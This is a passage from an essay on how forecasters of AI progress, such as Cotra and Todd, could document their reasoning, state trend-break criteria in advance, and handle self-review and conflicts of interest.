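Forecasters could avoid much of this reconstruction by writing down more at the start. In her review of her 2025 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra noted that she had predicted about $17 billion in AI revenue, while the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. She had misread the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, as asking for the year's total. But she then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misreading made no difference. If she had written one sentence about her method at the time, she would have known whether the misreading mattered. Epoch AI found that 22 of the 33 explanations survey respondents gave for their revenue forecasts were too vague to show which figure they had in mind.

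Her forecasts for 2026 are a better example to follow. She gave AI revenue a median of $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't, and expected to get four right in each list. If she gets all ten right, she was slightly underconfident, and if she gets only five right, she was badly overconfident. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, she gave a median of 169 but no range. The best score had reached 166 by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, so her median looks good, but nobody will be able to judge whether she was too certain or too uncertain about it.

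Forecasters should also say in advance what result would count as a break in the trend. Todd's forecasts often fell between the slower and the faster trend. He could have added that a FrontierMath score above 35% by December would mean progress was following the faster one. When the score came in at 40.7%, he would have known to revise at once, and a reviewer would have known that he had considered the possibility.

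It also helps to list what the forecaster has and hasn't read, and to say what happens if the measure changes. Manifold's one-sentence rule about corrected versions covered such a change. Todd gives no such rule for his 32% in his own account, so it takes a calculation to say how far off he was.

### Forecasters who review themselves

Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all graded their own forecasts, mostly because no one else was going to do it. Like the losing players in the stock market game, they had a motive to call a miss unforeseeable, even if they were sincere.

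Other conflicts of interest are less obvious. Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, published projections of the scores, ran many of the official tests and helped review the survey. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has the final say on how the Manifold question resolves. There is no sign that either has abused their position, and Epoch AI publishes a conflict-of-interest statement. Still, if a choice about the measure is disputed, a reviewer should check whether it favoured whoever made it.

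Forecasters are the best source on how they reasoned, so the review should include them. They can hand over their dated notes, correct factual errors, and publish a reply to the verdict, while someone else writes the criteria and decides the verdict. A forecaster who has to work alone can first grade someone else's miss of the same kind, write down the standard they used, and then apply it to their own miss.
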